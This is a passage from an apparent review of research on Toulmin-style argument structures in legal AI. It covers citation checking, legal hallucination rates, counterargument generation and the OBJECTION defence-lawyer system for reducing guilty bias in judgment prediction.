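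Grouping the text by role is largely untested because the large dataset has no role labels. Khatri and colleagues could try it only on sets of 44 and 20 cases. On the 44 cases, grouping alone lowered Llama's score from 68 to 61, but adding definitions raised it to 75. A few cases could account for both changes.

All these figures are about forecasts. Khatri and colleagues assessed the written explanations by measuring how much the wording overlapped with the court's, decided this was not enough, and read six cases themselves. They also had to ask for the yes or no separately after each explanation, because otherwise a model would occasionally write an analysis in which the plaintiff won and then answer that she had lost.

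Rhetorical roles are only loosely related to Toulmin's parts. A court's "analysis" may contain the warrant, its backing and several exceptions in one block of text, so a lawyer would still have to separate them to check them.

### Is there a system with all six parts?

*When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan that matches the main tasks of legal AI to the full set of Toulmin's parts. It assigns summarising documents and picking out key facts to the grounds, searching for statutes and precedents to the backing, and judgment prediction to the claim and its qualifier.

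Shao and colleagues use this scheme to organize the literature in a survey, and they ran no experiment on it. Some of the assignments are loose. For example, they put training on legal text under the warrant, although such training does not make a model state a rule. They also say they will cover rebuttals together with prediction, but their section on prediction does not discuss rebuttals. They write there that models now aim at qualified judgments "using frameworks like the Toulmin Model", but they cite no system that does this.

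In their 2026 review, Bex and Prakken discuss three projects that combine language models with Toulmin's scheme: one by Gupta and colleagues, one by Castagna and colleagues, and the Korean system for counterarguments. None of them both forecasts a judgment and gives reasons in all six parts. Published evidence about such a system therefore seems scarce or nonexistent, and the case for using all six parts rests mostly on work with shorter forms and on tests outside law.

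### A pedestrian crosses on red

A small case shows what the extra parts could add. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, use the example of a pedestrian who crosses on a red light and a driver with a green light who hits her. Suppose that she sues the driver, and that the file includes a camera reading of 62 km/h where the limit is 50. (The reading, the statute and the three answers below are invented.)

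A model might write this in free prose: "The driver is unlikely to be liable. He had a green light and was entitled to proceed, while the pedestrian ignored a red signal. Courts have long recognised the importance of traffic signals, and responsibility here rests with the pedestrian."

A reader can check the colour of the lights but little else. The answer does not identify any court or the rule that leads from a green light to freedom from liability. It also omits the speed, and nothing in it would prompt a reader to look for it.

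The answer, written as a syllogism, is: "A driver who enters a crossing on green is not liable to a pedestrian who crosses on red. This driver entered on green and this pedestrian crossed on red. Therefore the driver is not liable." The rule is now explicit, so a lawyer can see that it is too broad, because it would excuse a driver who saw the pedestrian and did not try to brake. The minor premise still omits the speed because the rule does not mention it.

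In six parts, the answer might read:

- **Grounds:** The driver entered the crossing on green and the pedestrian crossed on red.
- **Warrant:** A driver who enters a crossing on green is generally not liable to a pedestrian who crosses on red.
- **Backing:** Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act.
- **Qualifier:** Presumably.
- **Rebuttal:** The driver was speeding or distracted, he had time to stop, or the pedestrian was a child too young to understand the signal.
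- **Claim:** The driver is not liable.

The six-part answer is just as wrong as the other two answers, but its parts help a reader find two more errors. A reader who looks up section 12 finds that it gives traffic priority on a green light but does not cover who pays for an injury, so the backing does not support the warrant. A reader who uses the rebuttal as a list of things to check finds the camera reading, which defeats the claim.

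Some errors are hard to see even in this form. Prajescu and Confalonieri say that in this dispute the driver has to prove that he did everything he could to avoid the accident. If so, his care belongs among the grounds, and the model has misstated the law by listing distraction as an exception for the pedestrian to raise. Only a reader who already knows which side has the burden of proof would notice. It can also be unclear which part of the argument a statement belongs to. "The driver had priority", for example, could be a fact about the lights or a conclusion of law. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which supplied half the arguments in Gupta and colleagues' human test, reports the criticism that warrants and premises are easy to tell apart only in Toulmin's own examples.

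Prajescu and Confalonieri then list arguments for both sides and find for the pedestrian because her set of compatible arguments is larger. Dung's methods do not count arguments. His bolder method, applied to their list, leaves two acceptable positions: either the driver was distracted and is at fault, or he reacted as well as he could and the claim against him fails. This shows that the dispute depends on whether he was distracted, which is more useful to a lawyer than knowing which side has more arguments.

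### Parts that add nothing

A model can fill in every part of the argument and still give the reader no more to check than prose would. A common fault is the trivial warrant, which just joins the grounds to the claim in an if-then sentence, such as "If this pedestrian crossed on red and this driver had a green light, then this driver is not liable." Gupta and colleagues' raters rejected some of GPT-4's warrants, mostly because they had this form or repeated the reason or the claim.

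In law, trivial warrants are harder to recognise because real statutes often have the same "if" form. A genuine rule also covers other people's cases and appears in a source. The major premise of the pedestrian syllogism covers other people's cases but doesn't appear in a source.

Another language model could screen the warrants, but the evidence for this is weak so far. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on peer reviews of scientific papers. One model wrote the missing warrant, another accepted or rejected it, and a third graded it from 1 to 4. The resulting scores correlated with human ratings at 0.82 on one dataset and 0.27 on another. Replacing the grades with random numbers gave 0.79 and 0.19, so most of the agreement came from other parts of the score, such as the length of the review. If the models failed three times to produce an acceptable warrant,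 the claim received full marks for its warrant.

A backing can just repeat the warrant. For example, "It is well established that drivers with a green light are not liable to pedestrians who cross on red" adds only the words "it is well established" to the warrant. Castagna and colleagues' question about established principles would probably not reveal the repetition, since a model that treats the rule as correct will also treat it as established. Even a wrong citation is better, because a reader can look up Article 266 and find that it isn't about robbery, whereas "well established" gives the reader nothing to look up.

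A rebuttal can be too vague to apply, or specific but irrelevant to the case. "Unless exceptional circumstances apply" is too vague because it does not tell anyone what to look for. "Unless the traffic light was faulty" is specific and may be good law, but it is irrelevant if nobody doubts that the light worked and the file shows that the driver was speeding. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) describes a similar problem with questions that models write to test arguments, and its method filters out questions that someone could ask about any argument. The same filter would remove the rebuttal about exceptional circumstances but not the one about the traffic light, which someone would have to check against the file.

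The qualifier is the easiest part to fill in and the hardest to interpret. Bex and Prakken take a list of twelve from Toulmin's later textbook, from "necessarily" to "or so it seems", none with a probability attached. Unless somebody has counted how often a model's "very likely" forecasts come true, a reader cannot tell whether the phrase means 60% or 95%. Lera and colleagues did this for numerical forecasts of American civil cases, and others could do it for words, given enough decided cases. Even then, the count would measure how reliable the forecasts are, whereas "presumably" in Toulmin's sense means that the warrant has exceptions. Even if the rule about green lights had very few exceptions, a forecast that this driver will win could still be poor because he was doing 62.

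## Checking the facts, the rule and the authority cited

The grounds are the easiest of Toulmin's six parts to check, because the reader needs only the case file. The six-part answer about the pedestrian gave two grounds: the driver entered the crossing on green, and the pedestrian crossed on red. For each, a checker would find the relevant passage in the file and decide whether it states the fact, contradicts it or doesn't address it. She would also note whose account it is, since the driver's word about the lights is weaker evidence than a camera log. Then she would read the file for relevant facts that the grounds leave out, the only step that would turn up the reading of 62 km/h.

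Software can do some of this checking. *L-MARS* (2025), a system that answers legal questions, splits an answer into single claims, checks each one against only the source it cites, and gives it a label such as "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar fact-based approach to summaries of sworn testimony and also looks for omissions. A person still has to review the results, because such checkers make mistakes. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports a checker that scored 79.51 out of 100 on a public test of comparing claims with a supplied document, level with the best published system.

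Models seem to make fewer mistakes about the record than about the law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models drafted judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. They rarely invented facts, but they often cited statutes that do not exist or applied real provisions to the wrong point. Mistakes about the record still reach courts. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a Maryland case from January 2026 with four misrepresented exhibits or submissions and one invented precedent.

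### Five conditions for an authority

To check the warrant and the backing, a reader has to consult the law as well as the case file. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that invented cases are only the simplest kind of legal hallucination, and that evaluators should check whether the law licenses each important claim. They call this legal warrant. The idea builds on Toulmin, but they define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, rather than as a rule. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage the case has reached.

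The relation holds only if the authority meets five conditions, which a checker can take in turn:

1. **It exists.** She looks up the citation and confirms that the name, volume and page all lead to the same case or provision.
2. **It supports the claim.** She reads the cited passage and asks whether it states the rule, or something narrower, or just discusses the same topic.
3. **It applies here.** She compares the rule's conditions with the place, the court, the parties and the stage of the case.
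4. **It is current.** She checks whether anyone had amended, repealed or overruled it by the relevant date.
5. **It has the status the model gives it.** A dissent or a government web page may be accurate and still bind nobody.

The existence, currency and status tests apply to the backing. The support test checks whether the backing establishes the warrant, and the applicability test checks whether the warrant covers these grounds.

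Taranukhin and Shwartz would apply these checks only to consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a person does, such as claims about a deadline, a right or a choice of court. General background does not need them unless advice depends on it.

### An appeal deadline of 30 or 60 days

Their main example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A plausible answer is yes, under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). In Toulmin's parts, it looks like this:

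- **Grounds:** The user lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026.
- **Warrant:** The loser of a federal civil case has 30 days from judgment to file a notice of appeal.
- **Backing:** Rule 4(a)(1)(A).
- **Qualifier:** None. The answer begins with a plain "Yes".
- **Rebuttal:** None.
- **Claim:** The user has 30 days.

The grounds match what the user said. The cited rule exists, concerns appeal deadlines, and gives 30 days in ordinary cases. But the next subparagraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days if either side is the federal government or one of its agencies. The error is therefore in the warrant, which is too broad, and the empty rebuttal makes it harder to notice. A user who asked on day 40 would be told she was too late when she still had 20 days.

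If the model had written "except when a federal agency is a party" as its rebuttal, the reader could have seen the problem without research, because the grounds name an agency. A model that hasn't learned the exception can't include it, but the separate backing still helps, because a reader who looks up the rule will probably notice the exception in the next subparagraph.

The same answer would be correct if the user had lost to a private company. The claim and the authority would stay the same, and only the context k would change. A measure that checks only the citation therefore cannot detect the error, because the citation is real and relevant, and Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does set a 30-day deadline.

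### Eight failure modes and seven labels

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways a legal answer can fail. They do not match these failures to the parts of Toulmin's model, but the matching part is usually obvious.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The case, statute or quotation does not exist | Backing |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the proposition | Backing and warrant |
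| Authority status | A dissent, trial ruling or commentary appears as controlling law | Backing |
| Jurisdiction | The rule belongs to another court or legal system | Warrant |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete, overruled or not yet in force | Backing |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or the remedy | Grounds and warrant |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a mistaken assumption in the question | Grounds |
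| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority is missing or in conflict, or key facts are unknown | Qualifier |

A checker uses one of seven labels to record how well a source supports a claim. Support is direct if the source states the proposition and the case meets its conditions. It is inferential if the proposition follows from the source through a definition, cross-reference or exception, and partial if the source supports only something narrower, as with the 30-day rule in the appeal. A source can contradict the claim, or discuss the topic without addressing the claim, as section 12 did in the pedestrian case. A source is out of scope if it has no legal application, such as a California trial order in a British Columbia housing dispute. A question is unsettled if valid sources conflict or no source controls.

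A lawyer learns more from these labels than from "hallucinated", because she knows to narrow the claim when the label is "partial" and to find another source when it is "out-of-scope".

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the scheme in a small pilot. They wrote six prompts, including the two about appeals, and three short answers to each: one that applied the standard rule, one that refused to help, and one that gave only what the law supported and asked for any missing facts. They scored each of the 42 pairs of a claim and an authority in the 18 answers for support and legal warrant.

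All 18 answers passed on source existence and relevance, but only seven passed on response policy, which covers whether the system should have answered, narrowed the claim, asked a question, warned, declined or corrected the user. On the whole-answer labels, 13 of the 18 had legal warrant. Six of those 13 were refusals, which passed because a statement like "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" makes no claim that needs authority, but all six failed on response policy. Of the six standard-rule answers, only the correct one about the private company had legal warrant.

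These numbers mostly reflect how the pilot was designed. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the standard-rule answers to cite real sources and go wrong elsewhere. The perfect score for existence also includes answers that cite nothing, such as one giving a tenant a 30-day deadline without naming any law. The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish whether a citation is real from whether it is sound. It tested no deployed model, so it can't show how often real systems fail this way. It also doesn't establish that two lawyers would choose the same labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would matter less if assessing legal warrant rarely changed the ranking of systems that simpler measures give.

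### How often models cite false or misapplied law

The best-known case of invented authority is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers in New York filed decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin counts ten pieces of fabricated case law in the case, and the court sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

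Commercial research tools, which retrieve legal documents before answering, did better. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found errors in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to cover older versions of the products.

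Newer models do not always cite cases more reliably. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match, so these figures leave out real cases that do not support the point they are cited for. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

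*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examines eight systems that retrieve law and then answer. With GPT-5 and keyword search, only 1.5% of claims about the EU's data protection regulation lacked support, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one such claim. For the worst system, built on a small Llama model, that share of answers was 48.3%. On questions that a legal expert wrote separately, the GPT-5 system's share was 22.5% for the same regulation and 33.8% for a national civil code. Some of the counts are doubtful, because for several systems the share of answers that contradict the law is higher than the share that are either unsupported or contradictory, which is impossible under the definitions.

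*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying misapplied statutes. It tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering yes would have scored 50%. One question was whether Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. No statute allows it, but Westlaw AI answered yes and cited unrelated sections.

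The answer key, which government lawyers had spent months compiling, also had gaps. Filling them raised the accuracy of the researchers' own tool, STARA, from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

Lawyers working without AI also make mistakes. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), ChatGPT and three legal products all beat a baseline of lawyers doing manual research. The test used 200 US questions, and the market leaders did not take part (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

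These rates come from drafting and research tasks, not judgment prediction, and cannot be averaged. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that each study is a snapshot of particular tools and tasks. The rates still suggest that a reader should expect some false or misapplied authority, and that many of these errors will involve real sources. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

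Demir's own experiment suggests how this happens. Models read an excerpt from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to the case cited in the excerpt. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one, so the right answer was "none". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. But a template with a line for backing could encourage the same behaviour, so it should probably allow "no authority found" as an entry.

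### Can software check the authority?

Software detects invented cases fairly well and misapplied ones much less well. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted real citations from court opinions and legal briefs by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. Models given the text of the cited page caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in the opinions and 52% to 83% in the briefs.

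One citation for the principle that courts must read statements in context was altered to point to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" a sentence that was not there. A reader who relied on this explanation would have been given a second invented statement, on top of the wrong citation. GPT-5 made the same kind of claim in its explanations for about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed.

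With a stricter prompt that told them to look for the quoted words, models caught more wrong page citations but also flagged more correct ones. On the opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and this prompt caught 73.2% of the wrong citations and flagged 19.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, if a document had 100 page citations and five were wrong, the model would catch three or four of the five and also flag 18 or 19 correct ones.

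Checkers also depend on the databases they search. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave models search tools and asked them to find errors in excerpts from briefs. Their GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but most of its flags were wrong. The test included 132 real citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free US case database, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, compared with 25% for GPT-5. CourtListener also often lacks page numbers and does not record whether a precedent is still good law.

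Incomplete records can also make a checker miss real faults. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models noticed citations to outdated internet standards. Models given a complete list of replacements caught nearly all the outdated citations. When the researchers removed 24 replacements from the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 affected citations using the texts alone, but just one when it also had the incomplete list. The documents were technical standards rather than statutes, but a legal database with missing amendments could mislead a model in the same way.

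Taranukhin and Shwartz let a language model propose labels but want an expert to confirm them for high-risk claims, because automated graders have the same faults they are used to detect. A second model of a different kind can still help. Demir found that accepting a language model's answer only when a lightweight classifier agreed cut wrong citations by half, though people then had to review more items. *GANDR* (2026) builds claim-by-claim checks into the writing of the answer. It was validated only on authorities its developers supplied, so it has not been shown to find the right law by itself.

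### The cost of checking every claim

In the study by Das and colleagues, the GPT-5 system made an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the data protection regulation. At its error rate, a reader would have to check about 90 claims, or five answers, to find one or two without support. Dividing an answer into Toulmin's parts makes each check easier to define but does not reduce the number of checks. It may add some, because the model has to state rules that it would otherwise have left out.

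Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a benchmark of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 expert hours, or half an hour to an hour per prompt, even in a narrow area of law. That is feasible for research. A lawyer who wants a quick forecast is unlikely to spend that long checking it, but she could check only the claims that would change her advice. Courts may still require her to check citations. *GauntletScore* reports that in September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

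More time does not help when the law is unsettled. One of the pilot's prompts asks whether missing a bankruptcy appeal deadline deprives the court of jurisdiction. A careful answer is that it depends on the governing statute and the regional appeals court's decisions. Two experts could reasonably disagree on how to label a firmer answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz would record that disagreement rather than force a single label. They would also accept an argument for changing the law, provided that it is accurate about the current law, presents the change as an argument and discloses contrary authority.

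## Finding exceptions and counterarguments

A lawyer can confirm that a cited rule exists, is in force and covers the case, and still lose because an exception applies. Exceptions are harder to check than facts or citations because, if the model omits one, its output gives the lawyer nothing to look up.

In Bex and Prakken's reading of Toulmin, a rebuttal only names a condition that could defeat the claim, and a separate argument is needed to show that the condition holds. For example, an argument for the rebuttal "except in self-defence" might begin with "the dead man was still trying to kill him." A model can miss the exception, or it can name the exception but argue badly that it applies.

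### Why the opposing case goes missing

A model asked to explain why a defendant is guilty can answer fully without mentioning a defence. The input often favours a guilty verdict too. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) points out that the facts in criminal datasets usually follow the prosecution's account and that most recorded outcomes are convictions. It calls the resulting tendency to convict "guilty bias".

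Jeong and Lee measure it with two error rates. The false guilty rate is the share of innocent defendants whom the model finds guilty, and the false not-guilty rate is the share of guilty defendants whom it acquits. In one test, they gave Chinese cases to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. With a plain prompt, the model convicted 29.64% of the innocent defendants and 29.64% of the guilty ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish the two groups. Jeong and Lee then had it list the offender, the victim, the act and the state of mind, and reason through three legal steps. With this prompt, it convicted 96% of the guilty defendants but also 53% of the innocent ones.

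The structured prompt made the model far better at recognising guilt. However, the model still predicted guilty verdicts for more than half of the innocent defendants, even though two of the prompt's three steps covered defences such as self-defence and insanity. Adding structure may therefore not produce more balanced reasoning.

Having the model review its own answer didn't help either. On real Korean cases, self-review raised the false guilty rate slightly, from 84.49% to 86.28%. A general reviewer looks for gaps and contradictions, which an argument that omits a defence may not have.

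### Counterarguments from Korean judgments

*Objection, your honour!* (Park, Choi and Park, 2025) presents ALEX, a system that writes counterarguments for Korean criminal cases. ALEX retrieves material from earlier cases, mainly by similarity of meaning, and uses a language model to build networks of small arguments, each with a datum, a warrant and a claim. It evaluates them with a special version of ASPIC+, a framework that defines how arguments attack each other.

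An invented fraud case shows what such a network might contain. A restaurant owner borrows ten million won and never repays it in full. The prosecution argues that he never meant to repay, because he was already deep in debt and people in that position usually know they cannot repay. The counterargument is that he did mean to repay, because he paid instalments for five months and people who do so usually mean to repay.

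Bex and Prakken make three criticisms of ALEX. First, it has no backings, so a reader cannot tell whether the rule about instalments comes from a court or from the language model. Second, it does not define how one argument can be part of another. The prosecution's argument about the defendant's intention is one step in a longer argument for fraud, and the system needs a definition to determine whether defeating that step defeats the charge. Third, it is not always clear when one argument attacks another. Two arguments with opposite conclusions might defeat each other, or the better-supported one might defeat the other.

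Bex and Prakken say their own logic provides the missing foundation, and it does for backings and nesting. Its account of attacks is clear but too narrow for this case, because it allows only objections that match a listed exception. The prosecution normally has to prove the intention to cheat, so the instalments are evidence against one of the prosecution's grounds rather than a listed exception.

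A later system, from Park and Park's *Structure-Aware Counterargument Generation via GraphRAG in DNA Evidence Cases*, tries to reuse courts' replies to past arguments. Park and Park used GPT-5 to convert the courts' reasoning in 109 Korean rape judgments into graphs that record which statements support a conclusion, which ones conflict, and where the court found one account more persuasive. For a new defence claim, the system finds the three most similar past arguments, follows the links to the courts' replies, and has a model adapt them. Similarity of premises and similarity of conclusions each count for 35% of the ranking, and the type of inference, type of evidence and legal issue count for 10% each.

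Park and Park tested it on 36 defence claims to which the courts had given 45 replies. They scored each generated reply by how close it came in meaning to a real one, with 70% of the weight on the conclusion and 30% on the premise. A score of 0.6 out of 1 counted as a match. All three models they tried matched about 35 of the 45 replies.

That is a decent result, but without a comparison to a model that had no graphs, it is hard to know how much the graphs contributed. A simpler method might do as well. Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) favour direct, integrated prompts in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, a study of counterarguments in debates.

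In one case, the defendant relied on the absence of his DNA. The court replied that this was not enough to clear him, because the victim had washed afterwards. One of the models sometimes left out the washing and wrote only that missing DNA does not disprove the crime. A lawyer could use the court's version because it identifies a fact she can check.

Park and Park's graphs also collect only replies that courts used to reject defendants' claims, so they would help a prosecutor answer a defence but not help a forecaster notice one.

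### Adding a defence lawyer

Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already tried to make models consider innocence. Jeong and Lee credit them as the first to identify guilty bias explicitly. Their dataset, LJPIV, contains Chinese criminal cases that a model rewrote so that the defendant would be innocent, and they trained a model on it to reason through the three stages that many civil-law countries use:

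- **Offence:** Did the defendant's conduct and state of mind meet the definition of the crime?
- **Unlawfulness:** Did something justify the act, such as self-defence?
- **Culpability:** Can the defendant be held responsible, or was he, for example, insane?

In Toulmin's terms, the offence stage tests the grounds, and the other two test exceptions.

The rewritten cases can be odd. In one, a husband chokes his wife to stop her jumping off a building, keeps choking her until she stops moving, assumes she is asleep and locks the door behind him. Jeong and Lee suspect that models learn to acquit when a story has strange details like these, so they collected 3,412 first-instance Korean judgments (2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions). They found the acquittals by searching for phrases such as "lack of proof", and a police investigator checked which stage each acquittal belonged to.

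The OBJECTION system requires no training. One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer. At each stage, the judge reads the facts and gives a first decision. The lawyer reads both and writes a defence, and the judge then decides again based on all three. If the defence succeeds at any stage, the process ends in an acquittal. The lawyer must cite the facts and may answer "No Objection".

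One of their examples is a killing that followed a card game. A 76-year-old man who had lost money came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and stabbed him, causing superficial wounds. Someone took the knife away. The defendant pinned the man to the floor with a knee on his neck and called the police twice. He kept the knee there for about ten minutes, until the police arrived, and the man died.

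At the unlawfulness stage, the judge first found no justification, reasoning that the danger had passed and the force was excessive. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, that the ten minutes were the time the police took to arrive, and that the defendant had no other safe way to hold him. The judge then accepted self-defence.

The first decision had already considered and rejected self-defence, so the lawyer argued for a known exception rather than discovering a missing one, mostly by giving more weight to facts in the file. The judge accepted the lawyer's last point, but it is doubtful, because if someone else took the knife, there was probably another person in the room who could have helped.

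*Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a stricter filter for objections. An objection o to a draft judgment J counts only if it differs enough from the judgment, Diff(o, J) > τ, and the case text T supports it strongly enough, Sup(o, T) > τ. This should block many invented facts. It would not block an objection that is factually accurate but legally irrelevant, because the system adds supporting law only later, when it drafts an appeal.

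### Fewer false convictions, more false acquittals

The headline result is that OBJECTION reduced the false guilty rate on the Korean cases from 82.93% to 16.69%. The higher figure belongs to the model trained on LJPIV. Jeong and Lee also ran several methods that need no training, all with Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Method | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on LJPIV | 82.93% | 50.12% |
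| Structured prompt, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% |
| Self-review | 86.28% | 2.87% |
| Debate among models | 42.95% | 5.34% |
| OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% |

The LJPIV model is a weak baseline. Its two error rates imply that it got fewer than a third of the verdicts right, whereas acquitting every defendant would have been right in 62% of cases. Jeong and Lee attribute the poor result to the artificial training cases, which is plausible, but the switch from Chinese to Korean cases may also have contributed.

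Debate among models is a better comparison. OBJECTION produced about 560 fewer false convictions than debate did, but about 335 more false acquittals. Compared with the structured prompt, it tripled false acquittals, from about 130 to 404. Jeong and Lee defend this tradeoff by arguing that a court can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction.

That is a good argument about how courts should decide, but a weaker one about which errors a forecast should favor, because a defendant whose lawyer wrongly expects an acquittal may turn down a plea offer and receive a longer sentence. Real courts also acquit far less often than this dataset suggests. If 5 of every 100 defendants were acquitted, OBJECTION would predict about 34 acquittals at these error rates, and only 4 of them would be right. It would be a poor forecaster but might be a useful screening tool, since someone who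 reread those 34 files would find 4 of the 5 acquittals. Jeong and Lee present it as an aid for spotting overlooked innocence rather than as a replacement for judges.

The table makes the lawyer's contribution to the improvement look clearer than it is. When Jeong and Lee removed only the lawyer on one set of rewritten Chinese cases, the false guilty rate rose from 23.2% to 38.8%, but the false not-guilty rate fell from 21.6% to 2%. On this set, the lawyer had replaced false guilty verdicts with false not-guilty ones without reducing errors. On the other Chinese set, it reduced both kinds of error. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight rather than something that improves the reasoning.

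Results also depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, OBJECTION wrongly predicted guilt for 46% of innocent Korean defendants, compared with 37% for the structured prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini, the false guilty rate fell only from 59.7% to 58.5%, although the system identified the correct ground for acquittal more often. All of these models are old and fairly small, and a current frontier model may benefit less from a defence lawyer or respond to one differently.

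A reader could catch the fault in many of the false acquittals. Of the 404, 370 came at the offence stage, and in roughly 68% of those the verdict was "no" even though the elements of the crime were present according to the written reasoning.

Jeong and Lee also had police investigators rate the defence arguments in 50 cases. The arguments averaged 4.42 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the debate system, and scored highest for sticking to the facts. Investigators know criminal files well, but defence lawyers would have been a more natural choice to judge the quality of a defence.

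### Three moves with a precedent

Lawyers in common-law countries often argue about exceptions by comparing cases. Research on AI and law usually represents this as an exchange of three moves. Each case becomes a list of factors, which are recurring facts that favour one side.

In an invented case, a warehouse dismissed a worker after two written warnings and a hearing but gave him no chance to appeal internally.

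1. **Argument from a precedent.** The employer cites an earlier case that an employer won, in which the worker had also received written warnings and a hearing.
2. **Distinction.** The worker replies that the earlier employee had an internal appeal and he did not. He cites another case, which the worker won because there was no appeal.
3. **Reply.** The employer answers that in the worker's case the warnings were only oral, so it should not control a dismissal after written ones.

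Because each case's factors are listed, software can check the argument. Any factor the model attributes to a case must be on that case's list; otherwise, the factor was invented or misplaced. The employer's opening argument may rely only on factors that the current case and the precedent share. A distinction must use a factor found in only one of the two cases. Software can also count how many of the available factors the model used.

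If C and P share no relevant factors, the employer cannot argue from the precedent, and the model should decline to write an argument. Researchers test this by giving a model two unrelated cases and telling it to stop if no argument is possible. In one set of tests, models avoided inventing factors more than 90% of the time when an argument was possible, though they often left out factors they could have used. When no argument was possible, most of the models still wrote one.

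That last failure matters for any template with a field for exceptions. A model that writes an argument from an irrelevant precedent will probably also write a rebuttal when the law has no relevant exception, and a lawyer may spend an hour ruling it out. Abstention improved in similar tests when one model drafted the argument and others criticised and revised it. But the method can only be as good as the factor lists. Somebody has to decide whether a warning counts as "written", and the parties may dispute that decision.

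### Does the better advocate win?

Arguments that can make a model reverse a wrong conviction can presumably make it reverse a correct one too. Suttle's *Judge Dread?* raises the problem of how persuadable AI judges are, as several jurisdictions test or use language models to support judicial and administrative decisions. Some persuadability is desirable, since hearing lawyers would be pointless if their arguments could not change the result. But a model may follow the more skilful argument even when the facts and the law favour the other side.

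One of Jeong and Lee's experiments comes close to measuring this, though that wasn't its purpose. They wrote a milder version of the defence lawyer's instructions and ran the same Korean cases with the same model as judge. The false guilty rate was 58.84% with the mild lawyer and 16.69% with the standard one, a difference of about 900 innocent defendants. Jeong and Lee present this as a control that users can adjust, but it also means that the forecast depends heavily on a choice unrelated to the case.

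With the lawyer added, the model trained on LJPIV acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in one Chinese test set. According to Jeong and Lee, the model already leaned towards certain signs of innocence, and the lawyer strengthened that tendency.

Two features of OBJECTION probably make the judge easier to persuade. First, the prompt for the final decision presents the judge's own first decision as the prosecution's, which may lead the model to treat it as one side's case. Second, no prosecutor answers the defence. In the card-game killing, a prosecutor could have pointed out that someone else had taken the knife away. Under Dung's test an unanswered attack succeeds, so stopping after the defence has spoken will favour the defence. A fairer test would give both sides a turn, then swap which side has the better arguments while keeping the facts fixed, and count how many verdicts change.

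The danger is smaller when a lawyer decides what to do with the objections. Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments* describes a tool by the solicitor Larissa Meredith-Flister that asks questions about a draft argument and then attacks it. If an attack is weak, the lawyer can ignore it and leave her draft unchanged.

### Reading the rebuttal field

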